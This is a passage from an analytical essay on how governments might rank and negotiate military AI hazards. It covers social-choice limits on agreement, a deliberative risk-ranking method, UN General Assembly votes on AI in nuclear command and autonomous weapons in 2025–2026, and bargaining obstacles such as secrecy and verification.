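Ottonelli and Porello, in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that agreement on a dimension is highly demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. X's change of mind supports their objection. X had ranked the cyber tool last because it cared only about civilians. To fit the common line, it has to treat the loss of a mostly military network as more urgent than a drone that kills sailors, which means giving up much of its view of what matters. A government might concede this in a negotiation, but it would be odd to say it had agreed only on the question.

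There is also some doubt that deliberation has this effect. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated rational deliberation and found that it tended to bring groups closer to "single-plateaued" preferences, in which a person can have several tied favourites. They argued that the shared-dimension explanation does not extend to such preferences. A government that calls four hazards its top priority has preferences of roughly this kind.

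If the states cannot reduce their dispute to one dimension, they could try to keep several. List's *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* extends Arrow's framework to people who rank the options separately on each dimension. List found that, besides the threat of dictatorship by one person, there is a threat that one dimension dominates the rest, even if everyone's preferences are single-peaked within each dimension. A committee that set out to balance risk, scenarios and maturity might therefore end up ranking by risk.

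### When every state can refuse

Voting theory is of limited use here because a state that loses a vote on military AI can usually ignore the result. A UN General Assembly resolution, for example, cannot make a state sign a treaty or switch off a weapon.

If every state has a veto, the group can rank one hazard above another only when no state objects. The philosopher Allan Gibbard called such a group a liberum veto oligarchy. When X ranks by risk, Y by scenarios and Z by maturity, the three don't all agree on the order of any two hazards, so their joint ranking is empty. Without X, Y and Z agree that the drone and the cyber tool belong above the false alarm, which would be enough to decide what to leave until later. Without Y, X and Z agree only that the cyber tool belongs above the drone.

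Two states cannot produce the three-way cycle, because a majority of two requires both to agree. But even if they agree on a dimension, they may not agree on a complete ranking. Suppose one state ranks the cyber tool first, the false alarm second and the drone third, while the other ranks the drone first, the cyber tool second and the false alarm third. Both orders fit the line from rare disasters to frequent accidents, yet the states agree only that the cyber tool is more urgent than the false alarm. If their negotiators record each disagreement as a tie, the false alarm ties with the drone and the drone ties with the cyber tool, but the cyber tool ranks above the false alarm. They should leave those places blank, because disagreement about the order does not mean that the hazards are equally urgent.

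Votes could still be useful for decisions that commit states to little. An expert panel or a UN committee could vote on pairs of hazards to decide what to discuss first, since a state that loses such a vote only has to accept a different order of discussion. For binding measures, each government will compare the proposed rule with having no rule at all. A government may reject a rule on cyber tools because it has some, however high it ranks the hazard.

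### Hazards near the top of every ranking

Governments that cannot choose a method could begin with the hazards that rank high under all of them. The cyber tool ranks second by risk and by scenarios, and first by maturity. If the false alarm's probability falls to 0.0004, the cyber tool also ranks first by risk.

However, this hazard comes last if the governments count only risk to civilians, or if they rank by risk and its yearly probability is below 0.0125 instead of the assumed 0.02. Before the governments call a hazard a robust priority, they should vary its own figures as well as those of the other hazards, and test different criteria as well as different methods.

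The same approach could work for the thirty hazards that come from combining Sisson's headings with three kinds of system. Each method would give a top ten. If the methods were unrelated, only about one hazard would appear in all three top tens by chance. If five or six did, that would be a much stronger reason to start with those hazards, although the methods might agree partly because they share information. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, the US Department of Homeland Security had the similarly modest aim of reaching consensus on which threats stood out from the rest when it compared threats as different as terrorism, narcotics and invasive species.

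### Revising scores and weights together

The department was adapting a procedure that lets people correct both their judgement and their arithmetic. Florig, Morgan and colleagues developed it in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001) because earlier ranking exercises had described risks inconsistently and nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible. Experts define the risks, choose the attributes that matter and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Groups of lay people or officials then rank them. The team built a test around 22 health and safety risks in a fictitious middle school.

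Participants first rank the risks by judgement. They also weight the attributes, and analysts use these weights to calculate a second ranking. Where the two rankings differ, participants look for the reason and revise. They then discuss the risks and produce a group ranking, but each person's final ranking can differ from the group's.

In the three-hazard example, an official might judge that the false alarm should come first, but giving the three measures equal weight ranks it last (C, B, A). If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, the false alarm comes first only when risk has more than about 72% of the total. The official might decide that risk deserves that much, or might learn that new warning software will enter service in two years, not six. That correction raises the false alarm's score from 5.8 to 7.1, which is still last, so the official would have to reconsider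 either the weights or the original judgement.

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the procedure with 218 risk managers. Their judged and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent, and they were highly satisfied with the process. Most encouragingly for rival governments, different people and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about the relative importance of the attributes.

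The procedure also seems to work in China. In *Evaluating an analytic--deliberative risk-ranking process in a Chinese context* (Xu, Florig and DeKay, 2011), five groups of eight or nine Chinese participants ranked ten environmental hazards. The average correlation between individuals' rankings rose from 0.29 at the start to 0.70 at the end. The researchers compared the results with earlier American ones and found hints of cultural differences, but none that substantially affected the method's validity.

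Rare disasters are harder to agree on. In 2012, three groups of Americans used the method to rank ten homeland security hazards. One group put a terrorist nuclear detonation first and another put it sixth, and participants disagreed sharply about how likely it was. Officials ranking the hazard of a false alarm in nuclear early warning would probably be divided in the same way. Officials from rival states would also have instructions to follow and secrets to keep, whereas the people who ranked school accidents or pollution had little reason to hide what they knew.

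Even so, the procedure could help two governments see where they disagree. Fischhoff wanted a ranking process to record disagreement as openly as agreement. If they differ over a score, such as the false alarm's probability, the governments can ask engineers for better evidence. If they differ over a weight, such as how much a lost satellite matters compared with a dead sailor, more evidence may not help, and their political leaders will have to decide.

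## Which hazards states put first

Governments have said publicly which uses of military AI worry them, but much less about how they would rank those worries. Most of the evidence comes from votes and speeches at the United Nations, which mix a government's view of whether something is dangerous with its view of whether other governments should have a say in it. A government could regard a false missile warning as the worst thing AI could cause and still refuse to discuss its own warning system.

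On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command and control, on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
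| 80/58, military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

None of these resolutions is legally binding. The nuclear one received almost 50 fewer votes than the others, although it dealt with the hazard that could kill the most people.

### Nuclear command and control

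Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on this subject, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its preamble sets out two main concerns. AI could reduce human control and shorten the time for decisions, above all the decision to launch. It could also malfunction, be hacked or produce false outputs, any of which might lead to the accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These concerns cover several of Sisson's initiators, including model errors, outside disruption and unauthorised acts.

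The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this and ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It asked them to tell other states how they apply these policies, but only voluntarily and without harming national security. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

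These requests are modest. Mexico's delegate told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the text had no budget and created no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt complained that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition while seeking common ground, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted against the text and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

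All 118 states in favour were therefore asking other states to accept limits, so their votes are weaker evidence of their priorities than they might appear. Iran supported this resolution, which did not apply to its own forces, but abstained on the other two, which concerned weapons it could use itself. The vote did put some political strain on allies of the nuclear powers. Australia and Japan both rely on American nuclear protection. The United States voted against the resolution, but Australia voted in favour and Japan abstained.

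### Supporting human control and voting against it

France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly explained that they opposed the text only because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). In the next sentence, they repeated their long-standing commitment to human control. Governments mean different things by human control, so the two positions do not necessarily conflict.

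| Who made the statement | What humans must control |
|---|---|
| China and the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India, 2025 and 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2025 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI |

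Suppose a state's early-warning software discards satellite signals that it classifies as sunlight on clouds, and no officer sees them. The state still satisfies the wording that China and the United States used, because the president decides whether to launch. But it probably doesn't satisfy the wording of the Assembly's resolution, because nobody oversees that part of the system. China and India could therefore support human control of the launch decision and still find the resolution too broad.

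That explanation works less well for France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their own wording covers "informing" a decision, and discarding a signal affects what the president knows, so that wording would probably also require a human to check the software. Their stated reason, that the resolution says too little about benefits, does not fully explain their votes against it either. The resolution does mention benefits, though mainly for disarmament, such as better verification. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the benefits but voted in favour, and Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

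The remaining differences concern who controls the policy. When the three governments state their own policy, they decide what it means and whether to change it. Under the resolution, they would publish that policy at the Assembly's demand, then discuss it in forums where most states have no nuclear weapons. The resolution also treats human control as a temporary measure until nuclear disarmament. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

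The abstaining states had other objections. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India argued that AI could improve nuclear command and control, that states lack a shared understanding of the key concepts, and that the Assembly should not stigmatise a whole technology. According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the text left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command and control, and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and what they disclose about them. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-armed states.

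Russia told the committee that discussing nuclear AI separately from the wider strategic balance was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants. It also called the resolution premature because states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, which it said would make any commitment speculative and open to different interpretations.

This resembles Sisson's argument, with definitions in place of a ranking method. The concern is reasonable, since the four statements in the table differ in what they cover. But the resolution called for work on common understandings, so a government that wanted definitions first could have used it to start that work. The American and Chinese leaders also affirmed human control of the launch decision in 2024 without settling every definition.

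Some supporters doubted the text's account of the hazards. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the preamble's paragraph about malfunction and intrusion. It thought the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Negotiators ranking the hazards would also have to decide whether a hacked warning system counts as an AI hazard if an attacker could have hacked it just as easily without AI.

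Positions had changed little a year later. In October 2026, an Indian delegate again told the First Committee that humans should decide on nuclear use, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early warning as well as command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

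### Military AI in general

In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first resolution on military AI in general. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with six abstentions, as the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The risks it listed included an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of AI to non-state actors. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, especially on uses other than autonomous weapons.

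The United States voted for that resolution but, a year later, against its successor, 80/58, whose main practical step was a three-day informal meeting. Explaining its opposition, the American delegation said the new text risked leading towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The delegation also said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, according to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025).

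Neither objection is about how dangerous military AI is. In the same year, the United States changed its vote on autonomous weapons from yes to no. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, suggest that the change of administration and greater geopolitical tension help explain this. If two governments agreed on a ranking, one could withdraw its support after an election, even if the hazards and the evidence about them stayed the same.

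France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan co-sponsored resolution 80/58 but did not support the nuclear resolution. They were willing to discuss targeting software and other conventional uses of AI with the whole UN membership, but not to support the Assembly's demands about nuclear systems. China neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it.

The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly had opened it to all states as well as to the Red Cross, academics, companies and campaign groups. The United States stayed away, and the meeting ended without consensus on what to do. Klare reports that many participants feared AI could cause unintended escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths by speeding up combat decisions, which leaves less time for human judgement and allows errors to do more damage. Most of the discussion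 was about conventional operations, although some participants warned about nuclear command and control.

Russia opposed a binding ban on AI in targeting, but states had several other possible responses to consider, such as exchanging information or pledging voluntarily to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador proposed preparing options for the Assembly's autumn session.

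### What governments told the Secretary-General

The report that the Assembly requested in 2024 appeared in June 2025. It is the closest thing to an official survey of states' concerns about military AI, but only 31 member states, about one in six, contributed. Seventy-three replied when the Secretary-General asked about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this to mean that states have more capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them.

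The contributors named these challenges:

- less time for targeting decisions
- loss of human control, especially over the use of force
- malicious use
- wider technological gaps between states
- miscalculation and unintended escalation

Many added that the risks are greatest when AI supports decisions to use force or other combat functions. This suggests they would rank command and targeting software above AI for logistics or training, though they did not put the challenges in order.

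Some of these concerns fit Sisson's list better than others. Malicious use could fall under intentional disruption or destruction, and escalation is the danger in two of her three responses. Shorter decision times make several initiators more dangerous because an officer has less chance to catch an error, though they do not start a crisis by themselves. A technological gap is not on her list, but a state with few AI-enabled systems may still put it first because it fears an attack it could not resist or expects richer states to write the rules.

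Governments also listed 11 priorities for future dialogue. Only two are about a kind of system, namely weapons with autonomy in the use of force and AI that directly supports combat. The others are mostly tasks for diplomats and regulators, including compliance with international law, agreed definitions, confidence-building measures, better handling of data, and help for countries with less technology. A government could endorse all 11 without saying whether it worries more about a faulty drone or a cyberattack on a satellite.

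In his own conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans would make any decision to use them. He also raised AI's role in fighting in densely populated areas and uncertainty about how international law applies. His main recommendation was a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states.

Some states were already discussing the subject elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The first summit commissioned a report from an independent panel of experts, *Responsible by Design*, which South Korea launched during a Security Council debate in September 2025. The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. The United States led a separate political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. The Secretary-General's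 report records the view that such initiatives are useful but could fragment the work and weaken more inclusive efforts.

### Autonomous weapons

States have spent more time discussing autonomous weapons than any other kind of military AI. These are usually understood as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and a group of government experts has led the work since 2017.

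Ranking hazards by how mature the technology is could justify giving autonomous weapons priority now, since activists say that drones able to strike independently have already had some use. It would not easily explain why the talks began when such weapons were much further from service. Concern about machines that kill people without a human decision probably had more influence than any estimate of when the weapons would be ready.

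The experts did reach consensus that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Support has also grown for banning weapons that no one can use lawfully and putting limits on the rest, but states still disagree about which weapons belong in each group.

Much of the dispute is about definitions, which determine what hazards the talks can cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted to drop it because it could leave out weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. For example, Sisson thinks a crisis could start with a swarm wrecking an unoccupied radar station, which would kill nobody. A proposed clarification that non-lethal effects do not exclude a weapon won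 wide support, including initial support from Israel and the United States.

India, Japan and Singapore wanted the talks to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves. They warned that leaving out "identify" could bring in guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could make the scope too narrow.

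The experts came closer to agreement on human involvement. Most endorsed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase the chair introduced so that the required level of control could vary with the situation. Countries still disagreed about what it obliged them to do. Austria and Pakistan argued that humanitarian law already implies such control. The United States accepted it as useful guidance but denied that it was an existing legal requirement. India and Israel questioned whether it would apply during design as well as use.

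In September 2025, 42 parties to the convention declared that they were ready to move towards negotiations on a new instrument, without saying whether it should be binding. France, Germany and Pakistan were among them, but the United Kingdom was not. At the Assembly that December, China, Poland and Türkiye abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons. Poland and Türkiye had co-sponsored the resolution on military AI in general, so they were evidently more cautious about one type of weapon than about a broad discussion that was not aimed at a particular rule.

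A further resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva the following month. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

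The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. The conference also failed to review how states were applying the convention's existing rules.

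The Swiss chair called the result concrete and said that the two-year mandate would help determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Campaigners called it a delay. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Both the chair and the campaigners have a point, because the parties kept the talks going with the main military powers involved but had already spent three years on the possible elements of an agreement.

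### How the positions compare

The governments' statements on these votes do not rank the hazards, so the priorities in the table are inferred from what each government stressed most.

| State or group | Apparent first priority | What it will let others govern |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Freedom to develop and use AI, with human control of nuclear decisions as national policy | Opposed all three 2025 resolutions, but led a voluntary declaration in 2023 |
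| Russia | The strategic balance as a whole, with agreed definitions first | Opposed all three resolutions and rejects binding rules |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained on nuclear systems and autonomous weapons, but did not oppose general talks |
| India | Human decisions on nuclear use, without stigmatising AI | Abstained on nuclear systems and wants a narrow definition of autonomous weapons |
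| Pakistan | A wider range of nuclear AI risks, and human control of autonomous weapons | Abstained on nuclear systems, but supports general talks and a new instrument on autonomous weapons |
| France and the United Kingdom | Human control of nuclear decisions as national policy | Opposed the nuclear resolution but co-sponsored general talks; France also supports a new instrument on autonomous weapons |
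| Austria, the Netherlands and Switzerland | Lawful and responsible use, especially of autonomous weapons | Support UN talks on conventional uses; Switzerland also voted for the nuclear resolution |
| Mexico, Egypt and Zimbabwe | Human control of other states' nuclear weapons until disarmament | Want the UN to deal with nuclear AI; Mexico also proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons |

The last row does not describe every state without large AI forces. At the 2024 committee meeting, Pakistan complained that developing countries face considerable obstacles to obtaining technology for peaceful purposes, and China objected to export controls for similar reasons. Governments with this concern may care as much about access to AI as about its military dangers. They could reasonably suspect that richer countries would use a list of hazards to decide which technologies to refuse to sell them.

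States agree most widely that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States have said so, as have the many states that supported resolution 80/23. Agreement on conventional weapons is almost as wide. The members of the convention, including Russia and Israel, accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Many governments also fear that faster decisions will lead to mistakes and escalation. Several of these governments, including India and Russia, say that states still lack common definitions.

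However, most of this agreement is about a safeguard, human control. It could help against a faulty model, a distorted signal or an unauthorised launch, so governments can endorse it without deciding which of these is most urgent. It would do much less to stop a government from deliberately using AI to blind a rival's radar, since a human would already have made that decision.

Hazards are also hard to compare because states discuss them in separate forums. Members of the convention discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva by consensus. The Assembly votes by majority on nuclear command and on military AI in general, and until 2025 a separate UN working group dealt with the security of digital networks. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty meet without any nuclear-armed state. A diplomat in one of these forums can argue that a hazard needs rules, but has little occasion to argue that it needs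 them before a hazard discussed elsewhere.

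## Why states would bargain over the method

Even if diplomats compared every hazard in a single forum, they would have reason to argue about the ranking method. Governments would use the results to decide which military systems to restrict first, so before accepting a method, each would want to know how it would rank the hazards of its own systems.

### Who pays for the first rule

Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, describes a hazard that most threatens the weaker of two nuclear powers. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he warns that AI-aided reconnaissance and strike systems could let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. In a crisis, the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them.

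The size of a state's arsenal affects which hazards it wants to address first. In a hypothetical case, one state has 1,000 nuclear launchers, its rival has 100, and each acquires software that finds 95% of the other's launchers. If a surprise attack destroys every launcher the software finds, the larger force keeps 50 and the smaller one keeps five. The weaker state will want rules on reconnaissance first. The software gives the stronger state an advantage, so it would rather start with something else, such as its rival's cyber tools.

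Each state can find a respectable method that produces the order it wants. If the reconnaissance software is already in service and the cyber tools are not, the weaker state will favour ranking by maturity. The stronger state may favour counting scenarios, since analysts can easily list dozens of ways for a cyber tool to spread. A delegation can work out these results in private and then defend its choice on purely technical grounds.

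The weaker state may even have to bargain to get reconnaissance onto the list. All four types of government use that Sisson names involve disrupting or destroying something, and a satellite that finds every launcher does neither. The satellite is working as intended, so it isn't a technical failure either. Sisson's broader description of government use covers anything provocative or dangerous, so reconnaissance could be added if the stronger state agreed.

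States can share burdens more easily when each one both causes a hazard and suffers from it. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young argued that acid rain was easier to settle in Europe than in North America because West Germany was both a major producer and a major victim. Errors in early-warning software are similar, because a false alarm in either country could lead to an attack on both. The hazard from AI-aided reconnaissance is not mutual in this way, at least while one country's arsenal is much larger than the other's.

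When a rule burdens one state more than another, the state that benefits can offer something in return. The weaker state might accept early limits on its cyber tools if the stronger one agreed to limit surveillance of its missile bases. Both could benefit, although they would then be trading concessions instead of following a ranking. Ranking a hazard high also need not require a large concession. If the first measure on reconnaissance were only a promise to explain unusual satellite movements during a crisis, the stronger state would give up little.

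### Holding out for a better deal

Disputes over terms can delay cooperation even when both sides want it. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states nearly always face two problems. They must first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, then make sure nobody cheats. When they bargain, both sides prefer any agreement on offer to none, but they disagree about which is best.

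Fearon was responding partly to Stephen Krasner, who argued in 1991 that conflicts over who gets the better deal were more common than problems of cheating. Krasner's evidence came from global communications. States formed no common rules on satellite imaging of other countries, where power was lopsided and they disagreed about basic principles. They did form rules for dividing up radio frequencies, which no state could settle alone, but changed them as the balance of power shifted.

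A state that leads in military AI might see little need for a common method for ranking hazards unless it faces a hazard it cannot control alone, such as a false alarm in a rival's warning system. Even if both states want a common method for that reason, the more powerful one will probably have more say over which one they adopt.

Fearon concluded that a long-lasting agreement can be harder to reach. States that expect to deal with each other for many years have more reason to keep their promises, because they could lose cooperation later if they cheat now, but they also have more reason to bargain hard over the terms.

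Suppose Country A gains six points a year if the two countries adopt its preferred method and four if they adopt Country B's. It gains nothing while they argue, and the agreement ends on a fixed date.

- If the date is three years away, A can accept B's method now and collect 12 points. Holding out is better only if B gives in within a year.
- If the date is 30 years away, accepting now is worth 120 points. Holding out is better as long as B gives in within ten years.

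B can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for years. This is awkward for Sisson, who wants a shared method because it would make governance durable.

The obvious remedy is to adopt a method for a trial period, such as two years, and then review it. Fearon argues that short agreements are normally harder to enforce, but a ranking method needs little enforcement because it doesn't restrict anything by itself. The two countries could let the method expire and keep any rules based on it. They would have to argue about the method again at the review, but by then they would have some experience of how it works.

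### Failure rates that nobody wants to share

To rank hazards by risk, each state has to reveal how often its own systems fail, and an enemy could use those figures. If Country A admits that its ship-recognition software makes one error in 5,000 uses in clear weather but one in 50 in fog, Country B will know to move its warships in fog.

Country A could leave out the figure for fog, which would protect its secret and lower the software's rank. Omissions like this can change the order of the hazards. Suppose B owns a cyber tool with a true risk score of 8 and A owns a drone with a score of 5. If both countries report half the true risk, the scores become 4 and 2.5, and the cyber tool still ranks first. But if only B does so, the cyber tool scores 4 and drops below the drone.

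A government that expects underreporting will correct for it, which penalises honest reporting. If B assumes that A reports only a tenth of its failures, B will read an honest rate of one in 1,000 as one in 100, so A would have been better off reporting one in 10,000.

Ranking by maturity instead tempts states to misrepresent how close their weapons are to being ready. A state will exaggerate the readiness of its drone swarms to deter a rival, but play it down to keep them off the top of the list. It might do the first in public and the second in negotiations, leaving its rival unsure which to believe.

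States also hide what they would settle for. Fearon regarded this kind of bluffing as typical of international negotiations. A government that would accept any of the three methods may insist that only one is acceptable, hoping to win a concession elsewhere.

States can share useful information without revealing much. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their testing principles and documents about the testing process, but not the code. Country B would learn whether Country A tests its software in fog, but not how the software performed. Qi proposes a short incident template covering the time, the sector affected, how confident the state is about who was responsible, any signs of faked signals, and the steps taken to contain the problem. He would limit the exchange to establishing whether an anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, and leave blame for later.

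Such reports would also build up a record of serious incidents. The record would be biased towards failures the other side could see for itself, since a state loses least by admitting those. It would therefore be more useful for ranking drones that shoot at ships than for ranking software inside a command centre.

### Systems that inspectors cannot tell apart

A state that doubts its rival's figures might ask to inspect the systems. Its inspectors would face the two obstacles that Kahl raised, which he calls a "double-distinguishability problem": civilian and military networks share software, and platforms look the same with or without AI. An inspector who finds a hacking tool, for example, may not be able to tell whether a company uses it to test its own security or a military unit plans to attack with it.

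The research behind Kahl's warning compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It examined how easily outsiders can distinguish each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. States need closer inspections when the uses are hard to distinguish, and those inspections expose more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

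| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | What rivals agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature long-range ballistic missiles | Yes | No | Limits, with several ways to check them |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Yes | Limits that each state checked with its own intelligence |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | A ban on the spread of weapons, with inspections of civilian plants |
| Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | No | Yes | Nothing, despite repeated talks |

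The talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the two difficulties combine. Soviet negotiators often asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons because it could approach a satellite. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.

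The research groups AI with anti-satellite weapons and predicts the same result. That forecast may be too gloomy. States might refuse to limit their most widely used technologies simply because they would lose the most by doing so, whether or not anyone could check. But AI is even harder to inspect than satellites were, because a navy could load targeting software onto an ordinary drone overnight and delete it before an inspector arrives. It could not hide a battleship's guns that quickly.

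States have a reason to start with hazards they can check, even if others are more dangerous. Suppose one hazard causes 100 expected deaths a year and another causes ten. If nobody can check a rule on the larger hazard, it might prevent 5% of those deaths, or five a year. A rule on the smaller hazard that both sides can check might prevent 80%, or eight a year. If states have time for only one rule, they should choose the one on the smaller hazard.

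That choice is sensible as long as the governments score danger and ease of checking separately. If they lower a hazard's rank because it is hard to check, the larger hazard will appear unimportant, and nobody will fund research into better ways to check it. A state that benefits from an unchecked system would have reason to prefer a single combined score.

States could also regulate what militaries do instead of what they own, the approach recommended in the research for AI. This suits much of Sisson's list, because disruption, destruction and retaliation are all acts. A rule against disabling an early-warning satellite applies whether or not the attacker used AI, so nobody has to inspect the attacker's software. But the other side discovers a violation only after the damage, and has little to observe when the hazard is an unexplained error inside a model.

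Sun reaches a similar conclusion about missiles and bombers that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. He thinks technical attempts to separate nuclear from conventional systems may be impractical or even counterproductive. He would rather help each side judge the other's intentions during a crisis, for instance by combining data from several kinds of sensor.

### Fear and the pursuit of advantage

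States may distrust each other's proposals even when all of them want only to be safe. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz traced this security dilemma to the lack of any higher authority that could protect states or reassure them about each other's intentions.

In her reply to Sisson, Xiao finds many signs of this dilemma in the competition over AI. The United States has tightened export controls and foreign investment screening in the name of national security. China sees these measures as an effort to contain its development and deny it legitimate technological progress.

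The same thing could happen with a ranking method. An American delegation might propose ranking by maturity because it fears Chinese drone swarms. The Chinese delegation could take this as an attempt to hold back China's drones and respond by proposing a method that puts American targeting software first, which the Americans would see as hostile. Xiao recommends joint academic work on the ranking, and also that each side list the sensitive areas that are closed to cooperation and then stop adding to the list. A government that knew its most secret systems were excluded might be less suspicious of a method for ranking the rest.

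Qi describes the situation as "not simply" a security dilemma driven by fear, because both countries hope to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour rather than merely preserve the status quo.

The right remedy depends on whether fear is the only obstacle. A government held back only by fear would accept early limits on its own best systems once it became certain of its rival's peaceful intentions, but one that also wants an advantage would still refuse. Qi expects neither country to make concessions on its own initiative. If he is right, better communication will make the bargaining more civil but won't settle it.

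However, even a government that seeks an advantage does not want an accidental war. Qi sees the shared danger of losing control as the basis for cooperation. The two countries are therefore more likely to agree on how to rank accidents, such as false alarms and unauthorised launches, than on how to rank weapons that work as intended.

Sun expects political trust to decide whether any ranking works, and also wants agreed red lines and restraint in the arms race. Trust would help with hidden information, because a government that believed the failure rates its rival reported would not need to correct them. It would do less about unequal burdens, since allies who trust each other still argue for years about trade rules and defence budgets.

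States may also need trust before they can build it. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun doubts that the two countries can be open about nuclear weapons in the near term, but thinks they could start by promoting a system for classifying the cross-border risks of civilian AI that many countries would accept. This might lead them to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. They could practise ranking civilian risks without revealing military secrets, although companies and their governments would have commercial reasons to prefer one method over another.

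### Not knowing who will gain

Governments should find a method easier to accept if they cannot tell whom it will favour. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Young calls this the veil of uncertainty, an idea he takes from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Governments that can't predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time have a selfish reason to choose fair rules, since unfair ones could end up hurting them. This differs from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society, because governments behind a veil of uncertainty know who they are.

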